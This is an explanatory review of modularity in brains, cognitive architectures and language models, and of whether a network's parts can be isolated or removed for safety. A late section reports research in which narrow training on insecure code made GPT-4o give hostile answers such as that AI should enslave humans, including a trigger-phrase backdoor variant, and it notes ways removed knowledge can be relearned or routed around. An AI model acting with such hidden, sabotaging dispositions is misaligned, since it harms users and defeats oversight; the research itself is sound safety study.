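The softplus and tanh networks both did all 11 tasks with more than 95 percent accuracy. The softplus function gives almost zero for any strongly negative input, so a unit can stay nearly silent during a task that doesn't need it. The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't level off at zero, which may be why tanh units tend to take part in every task. The tanh network has no modules at the level of neurons, but it keeps the two tasks fairly separate at the level of subspaces.

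A method with so much freedom might find a separation in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several checks. In the motion and color networks, random transformations that stretched the activity by the same amounts had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned ones. Transformations fitted to shuffled answers reached 0.01. The method also did not separate pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay. The index for this kind of pair never exceeded 0.05 with either activation function. This agrees with Anderson's point about reuse in the brain, since two abilities that depend on the same part can't be separated by drawing the boundaries differently.

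The evidence from language models is less complete. In a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces for grammar and meaning, although sorting the neurons into two groups had separated nothing. They tested only whether each subspace grouped similar sentences together, which shows that the information is separable but not that the model uses it separately. They didn't remove either subspace to see what the model could still do. Removal tests matter because, in the motion and color networks, a single direction in the networks' activity predicted the strength of the motion quite well, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

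In the same networks, removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from about 87 to 72 percent. Both functions therefore depend on shared parts of the network as well as their own. So far, the method separates only two functions at a time.

Saha and colleagues write that most language models lack specialized neurons, while Han and colleagues found thousands of them. Han and colleagues examined neurons inside the feed-forward layers, just after an activation function that treats each neuron separately. Saha and colleagues examined each layer's output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. They also tried to separate grammar from meaning, a distinction that falls largely within what Han and colleagues treated as the single domain of language.

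### Why specialize without an energy cost?

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and active nerve cells use a lot of it. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain has specialized regions partly because assigning different tasks to different cells can leave most cells quiet at any moment, which saves energy. In an ordinary language model, the computer does the same arithmetic whether a neuron's activity is zero or large, and the training score doesn't penalize the number of active neurons. Specialization emerged anyway, so Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't require pressure to save energy. Developers do often penalize large connection strengths during training, and the study can't rule out that this different kind of pressure contributes.

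Han and colleagues suggest that interference pushes networks to specialize. To predict the last pages of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, deduce who had the opportunity, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this in the same way, the signals would be hard to tell apart. Interference also affects learning, because an adjustment that improves the model's arithmetic can damage its grammar if both depend on the same connections. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks lose old skills this way when they learn new ones. Using separate neurons for different skills would reduce both problems.

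This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because the researchers compared finished models and did not vary the amount of interference during training. Avoiding interference could explain why a network keeps functions in separate subspaces, but not why those subspaces would line up with individual neurons. In the example with two neurons, *a* and *b* share both neurons without interfering because they lie along different lines. The tanh networks learned 11 tasks without such an alignment. The activation function seems to determine whether the subspaces line up with neurons, at least in small networks.

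### Does the likeness to the brain show a general principle?

Han and colleagues compare their result with convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a common problem. If brains shaped by evolution and language models trained on text both divide their work between language and several kinds of reasoning, modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems organize themselves.

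The comparison is weaker than the one between bats and whales because language models learn from text that people wrote. People write about arithmetic and about their feelings in different places and in different ways, perhaps partly because they think about them differently. A model that learns the structure of this text may pick up some of these human divisions. The six models also aren't independent, since all are transformers and their training data probably overlaps heavily.

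The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues are a counterexample to a strong version of the principle, because they had no specialized neurons but did their tasks as well as the softplus networks. They fit a weaker version, in which a system that learns very different tasks tends to keep them separable in some form. Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that even this tendency depends on the data.

Brains also have a reason for specialized regions that artificial networks lack. Nerve cells that work together need less wiring if they are neighbors. A neuron in a language model has no neighbors in this sense, and connecting it to one end of a layer is no harder than connecting it to the other. The need to save wiring could explain why the cortex has a face area in a particular place, and interference could explain why the brain and a language model both keep faces or grammar apart from other things.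 A stronger test of the general principle would be a capable system with a different architecture that had learned from something other than human writing. If it also separated social from physical reasoning, human text could no longer explain the similarity to the brain.

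## Do AI agents built from modules still act as one agent?

The specialized neurons in language models were not planned, but some designers choose a system's parts before building it, often by copying a theory of the mind or brain. Agency is easier to study in these designs than in a person, because the designer can point to where the goal is stored and to the step that chooses each action.

### One rule at a time

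Cognitive architectures are software frameworks that give an agent the same set of memories and processes for every task. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares two well-known ones. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to model human behavior, while Soar, which Laird helped create, is mainly for building general AI agents.

ACT-R has separate modules for perception, movement and *declarative memory*, a long-term store of facts and experiences. The modules run independently and in parallel. Apart from a direct link between perception and movement, they share information only through buffers, small stores that each hold one bundle of related items. One buffer holds the current goal and another intermediate results. The agent's skills are if-then rules that test the buffers' contents and then change them. ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, which takes about 50 milliseconds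 in models of human behavior.

A simple ACT-R agent might add 47 and 36 as follows:

1. The goal buffer contains "add these numbers, starting with the ones", and the perception buffer contains the digits on the screen.
2. A rule that matches this situation requests the sum of 7 and 6 from declarative memory.
3. Declarative memory returns the fact that 7 plus 6 is 13. Facts that the agent has used often or recently are easier to retrieve.
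4. A second rule stores "3 in the ones, carry 1" as an intermediate result and changes the goal to "add the tens".
5. A third rule requests the sum of 4 and 3, and a fourth requests the sum of 7 and the carried 1.
6. A fifth rule stores 83 and changes the goal to "type the answer".
7. A sixth rule sends the command to the movement module. When that module's buffer shows that the typing has succeeded, a seventh rule clears the goal.

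The seven rules take about 350 milliseconds in total, not counting the time for seeing, remembering and typing. No part of the agent supervises the whole calculation. The steps happen in the right order because the rules check the goal and some change it.

If the phone rings halfway through, a rule for answering it may also match the buffers. ACT-R chooses between the two rules by how well each matches and by its utility, a number the architecture keeps for every rule. The agent then either answers the phone or keeps adding. If the phone rule replaces the goal, the agent can finish the sum later only by retrieving the old goal from declarative memory. An agent that never retrieved it would resemble Shallice and Burgess's patients, who remembered their errands but didn't do them at the right time.

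### Soar and the Common Model of Cognition

Soar also carries out one chosen action at a time, but many of its rules can fire in parallel to propose and evaluate the options. Its working memory has no size limit. Soar also differs from ACT-R when the agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent has to get into town, and its rules propose the bus and the train, but no rule ranks one above the other. Soar automatically creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace that records why the choice failed. There the agent might imagine both journeys or recall the timetable. Once it can choose, the substate disappears. A Soar agent can therefore take on subgoals that no programmer gave it, but each one exists only to resolve a problem in the state above it.

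In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what such architectures have in common. It has modules for perception, movement, declarative memory and skills, which communicate through a working memory that also holds the goals. It has no separate module for planning or language, since both are supposed to come from long sequences of simple cycles.

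In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested whether the brain is organized this way. They matched each component with brain regions. The usual matches, given in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, include the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for skills. Stocco and colleagues then predicted which regions would influence which others if the model were right, and compared these predictions with fMRI scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They did the same for six rival designs, three that arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three that connected them all to a central hub. The Common Model fitted the data far better than any rival, both within each task and across all seven.

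Sibert, Hake and Stocco found that the model also explained brain activity at rest better than six alternatives. In *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021) estimated the connections from the data without assuming the model, and found many of those the model includes.

This is reasonable evidence that the model's connections resemble the brain's. But the three researchers who proposed the model helped run the main test, and some of the same researchers did the other two analyses. The test also divides the brain into a few large components, so it can't show whether the basal ganglia select one rule at a time. Turner and Desmurget's review suggests that the basal ganglia mostly do something else. The model also has no language module, although the cortex has a specialized language network.

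### A module for discomfort

An ACT-R or Soar agent can learn, but programmers usually write its first rules. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent that would learn most of what its modules do. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and he presented the idea as a position paper, not a working system. The agent's *perception* module estimates the state of the world, and its *world model* predicts how that state would change. A *cost* module expresses the agent's discomfort as a single number, a *short-term memory* stores states and costs, and an *actor* proposes actions. The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task. For a difficult decision, the agent works like this:

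1. The actor proposes a series of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. The cost module adds up the discomfort in those states.
4. The actor revises the series to reduce the total, and the modules repeat the process until it stops improving.
5. The actor carries out only the first action or two, and the agent starts again from the new situation.

The discomfort in a state *s* is a weighted sum:

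*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*<sub>*i*</sub> *IC*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) + Σ *v*<sub>*j*</sub> *TC*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*)

The *IC* terms are built-in drives, such as avoiding pain or a low battery. The *TC* terms are learned predictions of future discomfort. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

Suppose a robot's charger is at the far end of a hot corridor. Crossing the corridor carries a penalty of 3 for heat and 1 for low battery, while staying put carries penalties of 0 and 5. With equal weights, crossing totals 4 and staying totals 5, so the robot crosses. If the configurator doubles the weight on heat, crossing totals 7 and the robot stays.

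LeCun wants the built-in drives to stay fixed, even as the agent learns, so that it doesn't drift towards bad behavior. But in this example the robot's choice reversed even though its drives stayed the same. Fixing the drives is therefore a weak safeguard unless designers also limit the weights, and limiting them depends on the configurator. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

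The agent is unified partly because it has only one world model. LeCun suspects that people also have only one, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. Using the same model for every task lets the agent apply what it learns in one task to another, but it also limits the agent to thinking through one complex task at a time. Giving each task its own world model would make the tasks easier to separate, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of shared knowledge. LeCun allows separate modules for practiced skills. The actor can train these to imitate the results of careful planning, and several can then run at once without the world model.

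### One language model in six roles

Other researchers build the modules out of existing language models. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, started from a strange weakness. Models such as GPT-4 often planned routes between rooms that had no connecting door, although they recognized the same moves as impossible when somebody asked about them separately. The researchers therefore gave these jobs to separate instances of GPT-4, each with its own instructions and no more than three examples. They compared most of the modules with parts of the prefrontal cortex:

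| Module | Job | Similar brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Divides the goal into subgoals | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and gives the reason | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the situation after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
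| Orchestrator | Judges whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

The actor proposes a few moves, and the monitor sends back any that break the rules. The predictor and evaluator look a short way ahead, and an ordinary program picks the move that leads to the best predicted situation. This repeats until the orchestrator determines that the goal has been met or the plan reaches a maximum length.

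Mondal and colleagues compared the planner with GPT-4 working alone. GPT-4 received either no examples, a few solved problems, or a few solved problems with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Disguised blocks" are block-stacking puzzles that use arbitrary names for the objects and actions. In the last three rows, the examples came from a different puzzle than the one tested.

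| Task | No examples | Solved examples | Step-by-step examples | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering goods between cities | 7 | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Disguised blocks | 0.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
| Routes on a large map, examples from a small one | – | 51 | 65 | 80 |
| Disguised blocks, examples from ordinary blocks | – | 0.2 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| Disguised blocks, examples from the Tower of Hanoi | – | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

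In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs without breaking rules about their order. With three disks, the planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when given no examples. With four disks, GPT-4 alone solved almost none, while the planner solved some and never proposed an illegal move. The gain was small on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. The planner got 87.7 percent of these right, and GPT-4 reasoning step by step got 84.7 percent.

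The gains don't come just from using more copies of the model. Several GPT-4 instances that debated the answer without separate jobs solved 16.2 percent of the delivery problems and 7.3 percent of the disguised block problems, about the same as one instance with examples. Without the monitor, 31 percent of the moves in the three-disk version were illegal, compared with none when the researchers removed other modules instead. Removing the task decomposer or the look-ahead also reduced the number of problems solved.

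These results are good evidence for separating the roles, but not for this particular set of six. The researchers left out the look-ahead on the delivery and block problems because it cost too much, and left out the task decomposer on the route problems. The planner still failed about three quarters of the delivery and block problems. Developers have since trained single models to reason at length before answering, and a comparison with GPT-4 can't show whether these models would gain as much from separate modules.

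The similarity to the cortex is also loose. Every module is the same network, so the monitor has the same knowledge as the actor, and only its instructions make it a monitor. In the terms of the hopeful argument, the modules are easy to separate but have no specialized knowledge. Removing one removes a step from the procedure but none of GPT-4's knowledge.

*Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) proposes agents with modules modeled on areas of the cortex. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that language models resemble patients with prefrontal damage, who keep their speech and knowledge but can't carry out plans. It recommends an "Artificial Prefrontal Cortex", separate from the language model, that would divide up goals, manage working memory and choose tools. The comparison overstates the evidence, because Shallice and Burgess's patients did run errands, though badly. A model could also fail at long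 tasks because small mistakes add up, not because it lacks an executive part. But a separate executive would be useful for safety even if the comparison is wrong, because people could inspect the agent's goals in one place.

### Four needs and one body

In LeCun's design the drives conflict, but the cost module combines them into one number before the agent plans. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, left the drives in conflict until the agent chose an action. Their simulated agent moves around a grid with four resources, which might stand for needs such as food and water. It has an internal level for each resource, which falls with every step and should stay at 5. Each resource is most plentiful in a different corner, so the agent can't meet all its needs by standing still.

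The researchers compared two designs with the same number of adjustable parameters. In one, a single learner was rewarded for reducing the agent's overall need, and in the other, each of four learners was rewarded for reducing only one need. They measured each need as the square of its distance from a target, so going from 3 units short to 2 earns a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while going from 1 unit short to the target earns only 1. Urgent needs therefore have more influence on what the agent does.

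The four learners each estimate the value of every possible move. A simple program adds up the estimates for each move, and the agent normally makes the move with the highest total. With made-up numbers for two of the needs, the choice might look like this:

| Move | Value for food | Value for water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| East | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| South | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| West | 1 | 1 | 2 |

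North is best for food and south is best for water, but the agent goes east, a compromise that neither learner would have chosen.

The agent with four learners did better than the agent with one in several ways. The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves to learn where things were. The four learners matched or beat the best single learner with almost no random moves, probably because meeting one need took the agent to places where the other learners could discover something. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single learner then lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four learners kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, reports that such agents also coped well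 as the number of needs increased. It suggests that similar advantages may explain why people seem to have multiple selves.

That explanation goes well beyond the 2022 experiment, in which a reward lost half its value with each step of delay, so one ten steps away was worth about a thousandth of an immediate one. The agent's conflicts were about where to go next, and adding up values might work less well for long-term plans.

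Still, the experiment shows that parts with conflicting goals can form an agent that meets its needs better than a single-goal agent does. So conflict between parts doesn't prevent agency if they share a body and a rule for deciding what it does. Drexler's competing critics are different because they don't choose actions together.

### What is left without the goal?

All of these designs are modular, but they differ in what would remain if someone removed the goal:

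| Design | Where the goal is | What chooses the action | What would remain without the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Goal buffer | Best match and highest utility among the rules | Facts, skills and any rules that don't test for a goal |
| Soar | Working memory | Selection of one proposed action | Facts, skills and reactions to events |
| LeCun's proposal | Built-in drives, learned costs and the configurator's weights | Actor, by reducing predicted discomfort | World model and practiced skills |
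| Mondal and colleagues' planner | Text supplied at the start | Search through predicted situations | Modules that can still answer separate requests |
| Dulberg and colleagues' agent | Four separate rewards | Highest total value | After removing one learner, an agent that serves the other three needs |

LeCun's agent and the agent with four learners are both modular and agentic. Their goals are never finished, because a battery runs down again after every charge. The agent with four learners comes closest to having removable goals, since a designer could probably delete the learner for one need and leave the rest working. But removing a goal may not be enough to stop the behavior it led to. LeCun's agent runs practiced skills without the cost module, so if it had learned to plug itself in, it might keep doing so after its designers deleted the drive that made this worthwhile.

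The planner most closely resembles one of Drexler's services. It receives a goal, returns a plan and stops. But a short program that kept sending it new goals and carrying out its plans would make it part of an agent without any change to the modules. ACT-R and Soar can be used as services or as agents. An ACT-R agent that clears its goal after typing 83 behaves like a calculator. If it had one more rule that looked for another sum whenever the goal buffer was empty, it would keep working indefinitely.

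Many of the parts could also work as separate tools. Declarative memory retrieves facts on request, and the monitor checks moves against rules. LeCun's world model would be the most valuable, because it could predict the results of an action for a person who then decided what to do. He expects it to learn mainly by predicting missing or future information, which doesn't require giving it drives.

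Designers can remove a goal only if they know where it is. In ACT-R, people can read the rules and check whether any creates a new goal. Each module of the planner, however, contains a whole language model, and deleting the text of the goal would not remove any tendencies the model acquired in training.

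## Can a network's internal modules be separated like services?

A developer can remove the monitor from Mondal and colleagues' planner, but the parts inside a single network are not so clearly separated. They exchange information at every layer, and training usually adjusts them all together. For these parts to work as services, a developer would need to be able to improve, restrict or switch off one of them while the rest of the network kept working as before.

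### Strong interactions inside parts, weak ones between them

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a kind of system whose parts might be separable like services. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

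Suppose the building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table gives made-up figures for how far the temperature in one cubicle (the row) moves towards that of another (the column) in an hour, as a percentage of the difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 40 | – | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | – | 40 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | – |

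If A1 is 10 degrees warmer than A2, the difference shrinks to 1.8 degrees after an hour and 0.3 after two. If room A is 10 degrees warmer than room B, the difference is still 9.6 degrees after an hour, but only 3.8 after a day. The rooms would seem almost independent to someone who measured for only an hour, but their effect on each other is clear after a day.

An ablation experiment produces a similar table for a neural network. Each row is a part that researchers disable, each column is a kind of task, and each entry is the accuracy lost. If the large numbers all lie on the diagonal, the network is nearly decomposable for those tasks. Han and colleagues' language models came fairly close, because disabling one domain's neurons mainly harmed that domain.

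Such a table is still weak evidence that a part could run as a separate service, partly because each test task belongs mostly to one domain, while real requests mix domains. In an example from the Swiss university EPFL, Emma wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends but knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to mention it. A model without its social module could pass every arithmetic test and still answer "20 francs each."

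Restricting a part is harder than showing that the other parts don't need it, because the others must also be unable to do its job. A model whose accuracy falls from 85 percent to 59 percent still has much of the ability. Developing a part alone tests separation over a longer period, like the day in Simon's building. Each round of further training may slightly change what the part passes to the others, and these changes can add up.

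The table also omits anything the parts share. If one boiler heats both rooms, the rooms may exchange little heat, but nobody can shut down the boiler for room A alone.

### Experts modeled on brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built a language model with four experts in every layer. The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, the logic expert to the multiple-demand network, and the social expert to the theory-of-mind network. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. The researchers started from finished language models with one to three billion parameters:

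1. They copied each layer four times, one copy per expert, and added a router that sends each token to one expert.
2. They collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of the four domains. Each expert trained on its own sentences.
3. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers.
4. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 examples of instructions and responses.

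The fourth stage made up most of the training and did not require the experts to stay specialized, but they largely did. The router sent most of the tokens in mathematics problems to the logic expert and most of those in emotional texts to the social expert. In the early layers, it mainly chose the language expert.

Disabling an expert had the effect a designer of services would want. According to the project's website, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), removing the logic expert caused large drops on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. An early version of the model, built on a small Llama model, solved 34.7 percent of a set of school word problems, compared with 35.7 percent for the same Llama model without experts. Removing the expert that the researchers judged least relevant raised the score to 39.0 percent. Some of the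 later gains are probably inflated, because on two broad exams AlKhamissi and colleagues reported the best score they got from removing either one expert or none. On these exams, some groups of subjects relied on one expert and others on several.

Switching off the social expert seems unlikely to harm arithmetic. Removing the logic expert seems a less reliable way to restrict arithmetic, because every expert began as a copy of the same layer. The social expert therefore started with the original model's arithmetic ability, and short training on social problems may not have erased it. The experts also share context, because each token can draw on all earlier tokens, whichever expert processed them.

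Routing is another difficulty, a version of Fodor's question about what sends each problem to the right module. If a developer restricts an expert by configuring the router to avoid it, the router might still send a request about explosives phrased as a cooking question to an unrestricted expert.

### A part that is enough for a subject

Wang and colleagues trained EMO, their mixture of experts, without naming any domains in advance. They relied on the fact that the words in one document are usually about the same subject. For each training document, the router averaged each expert's scores across the document's tokens, formed a pool from the highest-scoring experts, and picked each token's eight experts from that pool. The pool's size varied randomly between documents so that the model would learn to work with pools of many sizes. In ordinary mixtures, the router can pick any experts for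 each token, and a single document uses most of the experts.

This one constraint produced groups of experts for subjects such as health, politics and film reviews. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to an exam subject lowered scores by about one percentage point, compared with ten for the ordinary mixture. Keeping only an eighth lowered them by three points, compared with 15. The full model did about as well as the ordinary mixture on general exams and slightly worse on the school word problems (12.0 against 13.9 percent).

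These figures show that a quarter of the experts is enough for a subject. A developer who wants to block the subject needs evidence that the other three quarters are not enough, since both groups may have the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could disable biomedical experts where misuse is a risk, but their main experiments test whether the chosen experts can work without the others. EMO's experts also share the attention layers and one expert that processes every token, and any of these might hold some biomedical knowledge.

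In a first attempt at developing part of a model separately, Wang and colleagues trained 32 experts further on their own and put them back among the original 128. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts alone. The remaining experts had not adapted to the change, and the router could still send tokens to them. A firm that upgrades one service separately often has the same trouble with the services around it.

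### Confining knowledge while the network trains

A developer who wants a network without dangerous knowledge of biology can delete the relevant documents from the training data, but identifying them is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a program that catches 98 percent of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it would discard over 8 percent of the training data. A vaccine laboratory using the network would also lack the discarded knowledge.

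*Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, proposes letting the developer decide which documents may change which part of the network. Training normally calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error on a document, then adjusts them all to reduce that error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these adjustments by zero. If a virology document would adjust one parameter by 0.3 and another by 0.8, and only the second belongs to the virology part, multiplying by the mask (0, 1) leaves 0 and 0.8, so the document doesn't change the first parameter.

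Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on a network with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They wanted to confine biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text:

1. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.
2. When the network trained on an article labeled as biology, they changed only the reserved parameters.
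3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. They trained on the remaining articles in the ordinary way, although some of these contained biology that the labels had missed.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The fourth step would ruin a simple filter, because the whole network would learn from the unlabeled biology text. It did less harm here because, once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on its subject changes mostly that part. Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a smaller network trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the network was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary network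 trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7 percent of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Larger networks leaked less, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than filtering did for any given level of general knowledge, and its cost was equivalent to 5 or 6 percent more computing. The researchers then tried to restore the biology by training each network on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary network:

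| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a finished network (a method called RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology, then deleting the reserved part | 350 | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million tokens of labeled biology, and relearning took roughly two thirds as many. Confining the biology knowledge removed it almost as thoroughly as if the network had never read the material, whereas altering a finished network mostly hid it. Part of the advantage over simple filtering may exist because the network with confined biology was slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered networks of similar general ability, most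 of that advantage disappeared by the end of the relearning.

The researchers call their result a proof of concept. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and Wikipedia's biology articles are only a substitute for dangerous knowledge. They also measured how well a network predicted biology text, not what someone could do with its help. A user can paste the missing information into the request. Retraining can also restore a removed ability, much as the right hemisphere can take on language after a stroke at birth, so the protection is weakest when outsiders have the parameters and can train them.

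*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one network. Its method, GRAM, adds modules to the network and limits which data updates them. It was tested on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Deleting a module gives a network close to one trained without that subject, so a vaccine laboratory could use the network with its virology module while the public used a version without it. Filtering would require a separate training run for every combination of abilities, whereas GRAM needs only one. With five combinations, GRAM required a fifth as much training.

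### Modules that their owners can leave out

Other developers train the modules separately from the start. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Weijia Shi and colleagues describe a way to use data whose owners won't hand it over, such as a publisher's archive. Each owner trains an expert on its own data. The developers then combine these experts with one trained on public data, without training them all together, and use a router that recognizes the experts' subjects. Anyone who lacks permission to use the archive can run the model without that expert, without retraining it.

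On seven specialized collections of text standing in for private data, combining FlexOlmo's experts improved results by an average of 41 percent over the public expert alone, enough to raise a score of 30 to about 42. The combined model also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computing. Wang and colleagues object that dividing the data into subjects in advance restricts what a model can learn and limits its overall performance. The two results don't directly conflict, because FlexOlmo's comparison includes the subjects its experts were built for, while Wang and colleagues are interested in general ability.

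FlexOlmo comes closest to Drexler's services. Leaving out an expert removes what the model learned from that expert's data, because the data never adjusted the other experts. But this guarantee covers only the expert's own data, so it suits a publisher better than a safety regulator. If public web pages explain how to make a nerve agent, the public expert can learn it, and leaving out a chemical company's expert removes only what the company's data added.

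### Narrow training with broad effects

All of these methods sort knowledge by subject, but a model's dispositions can affect its answers on every subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

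When the user in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the model wrote the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere, so the code alone did not cause the hostility. The model seems to have picked up something like the character of an assistant who would secretly sabotage a user, and that character spread to other tasks. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave hostile answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. An ablation table built from tests without that phrase would have shown no interaction between coding and anything else.

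Later work supports the idea of a shared disposition. OpenAI researchers (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after this kind of training and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model hostile, and weakening it improved the model's behavior. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the change. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activity of one model that had turned hostile after narrow training. Removing the same direction from models trained on other narrow subjects largely stopped their hostile answers too.

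Poor training data for a coding module could make the model hostile to people who ask about medicine, which is a problem for anyone hoping to develop that module separately. However, the experiments let training change many parts of the network at once, so they don't show what would happen if it could change only a removable coding module. Removing the module might then remove the hostility. While the module was running, though, the hostility might still affect other subjects, because later layers use the module's output.

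### A shared workspace in language models

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like the workspace of Baars and Dehaene. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* that the lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern makes the word "spider" much more likely in one text and slightly more likely in another, and its average effect on other words is close to zero, it represents a concept that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

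The researchers call the set of such patterns the J-space. They argue that its contents are available for report, reasoning and flexible use, while most of the model's processing stays outside it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, place it in a band of intermediate layers. They wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. Their criticism is informed, since they helped develop global workspace theory, but other laboratories still have to repeat the experiment on their own models.

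If the finding holds, specialized parts contribute to a representation that other parts can use, much as Barrett's modules post results to a common pool. A developer might remove the chemistry part and leave the shared space working, as FlexOlmo leaves out an expert. But the shared space would be hard to offer as a service for one subject, because its value comes from carrying many subjects. The brain's multiple-demand network presents a similar difficulty. Sharing has a safety advantage, though, because a space that holds what the model is about to say or reason with is a good place to look for signs of trouble.

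Saha and colleagues found that functions can occupy separate subspaces of the same population of neurons. A developer might therefore be able to block chemistry inside the shared space without blocking anything else, if the separation holds when people combine chemistry with other subjects.

### One training objective for every part

In an ordinary language model, training adjusts every part to reduce the same error in predicting text. Later training often rewards the whole model for finishing a task or pleasing a user. The parts are like departments whose bonuses all depend on one company target, so a department that did its own job well at the expense of that target would lose its bonus.

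A shared objective can make parts work together, but it doesn't by itself give them a goal. For example, a network trained to predict chess commentary doesn't need goals of its own to score well. The danger that the system will acquire goals grows when the reward depends on completing a task over many steps, because every part that helps the system keep going earns the same credit. In Byrnes's account of the brain, shared reward signals play a similar role.

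FlexOlmo trains its experts separately, and GRAM limits which data can update its modules. But if a developer combined such modules and then trained the combination by rewarding it for completing long projects, the modules might adapt to each other. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' model, the experts kept their subject specialties through a long final stage of joint training. Separate subjects can therefore survive a shared objective, but this doesn't show that separate behavior would.

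### Can developers choose the boundaries themselves?

A supporter of modular AI can now make a case that barely depends on the brain:

1. Developers can decide, before training, which part of a network will learn a dangerous subject.
2. Deleting that part leaves the network close to one that never studied the subject.
3. A network that never studied a subject can't secretly keep it.
4. Therefore developers can separate chosen abilities as well as they can separate services, whatever boundaries would have formed by themselves.

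This argument doesn't assume that specialized modules can be separated, which is the weakest step in the optimistic argument from the brain. It relies on a training procedure that researchers can test rather than a claim about specialized systems, and tests on small networks support the second premise.

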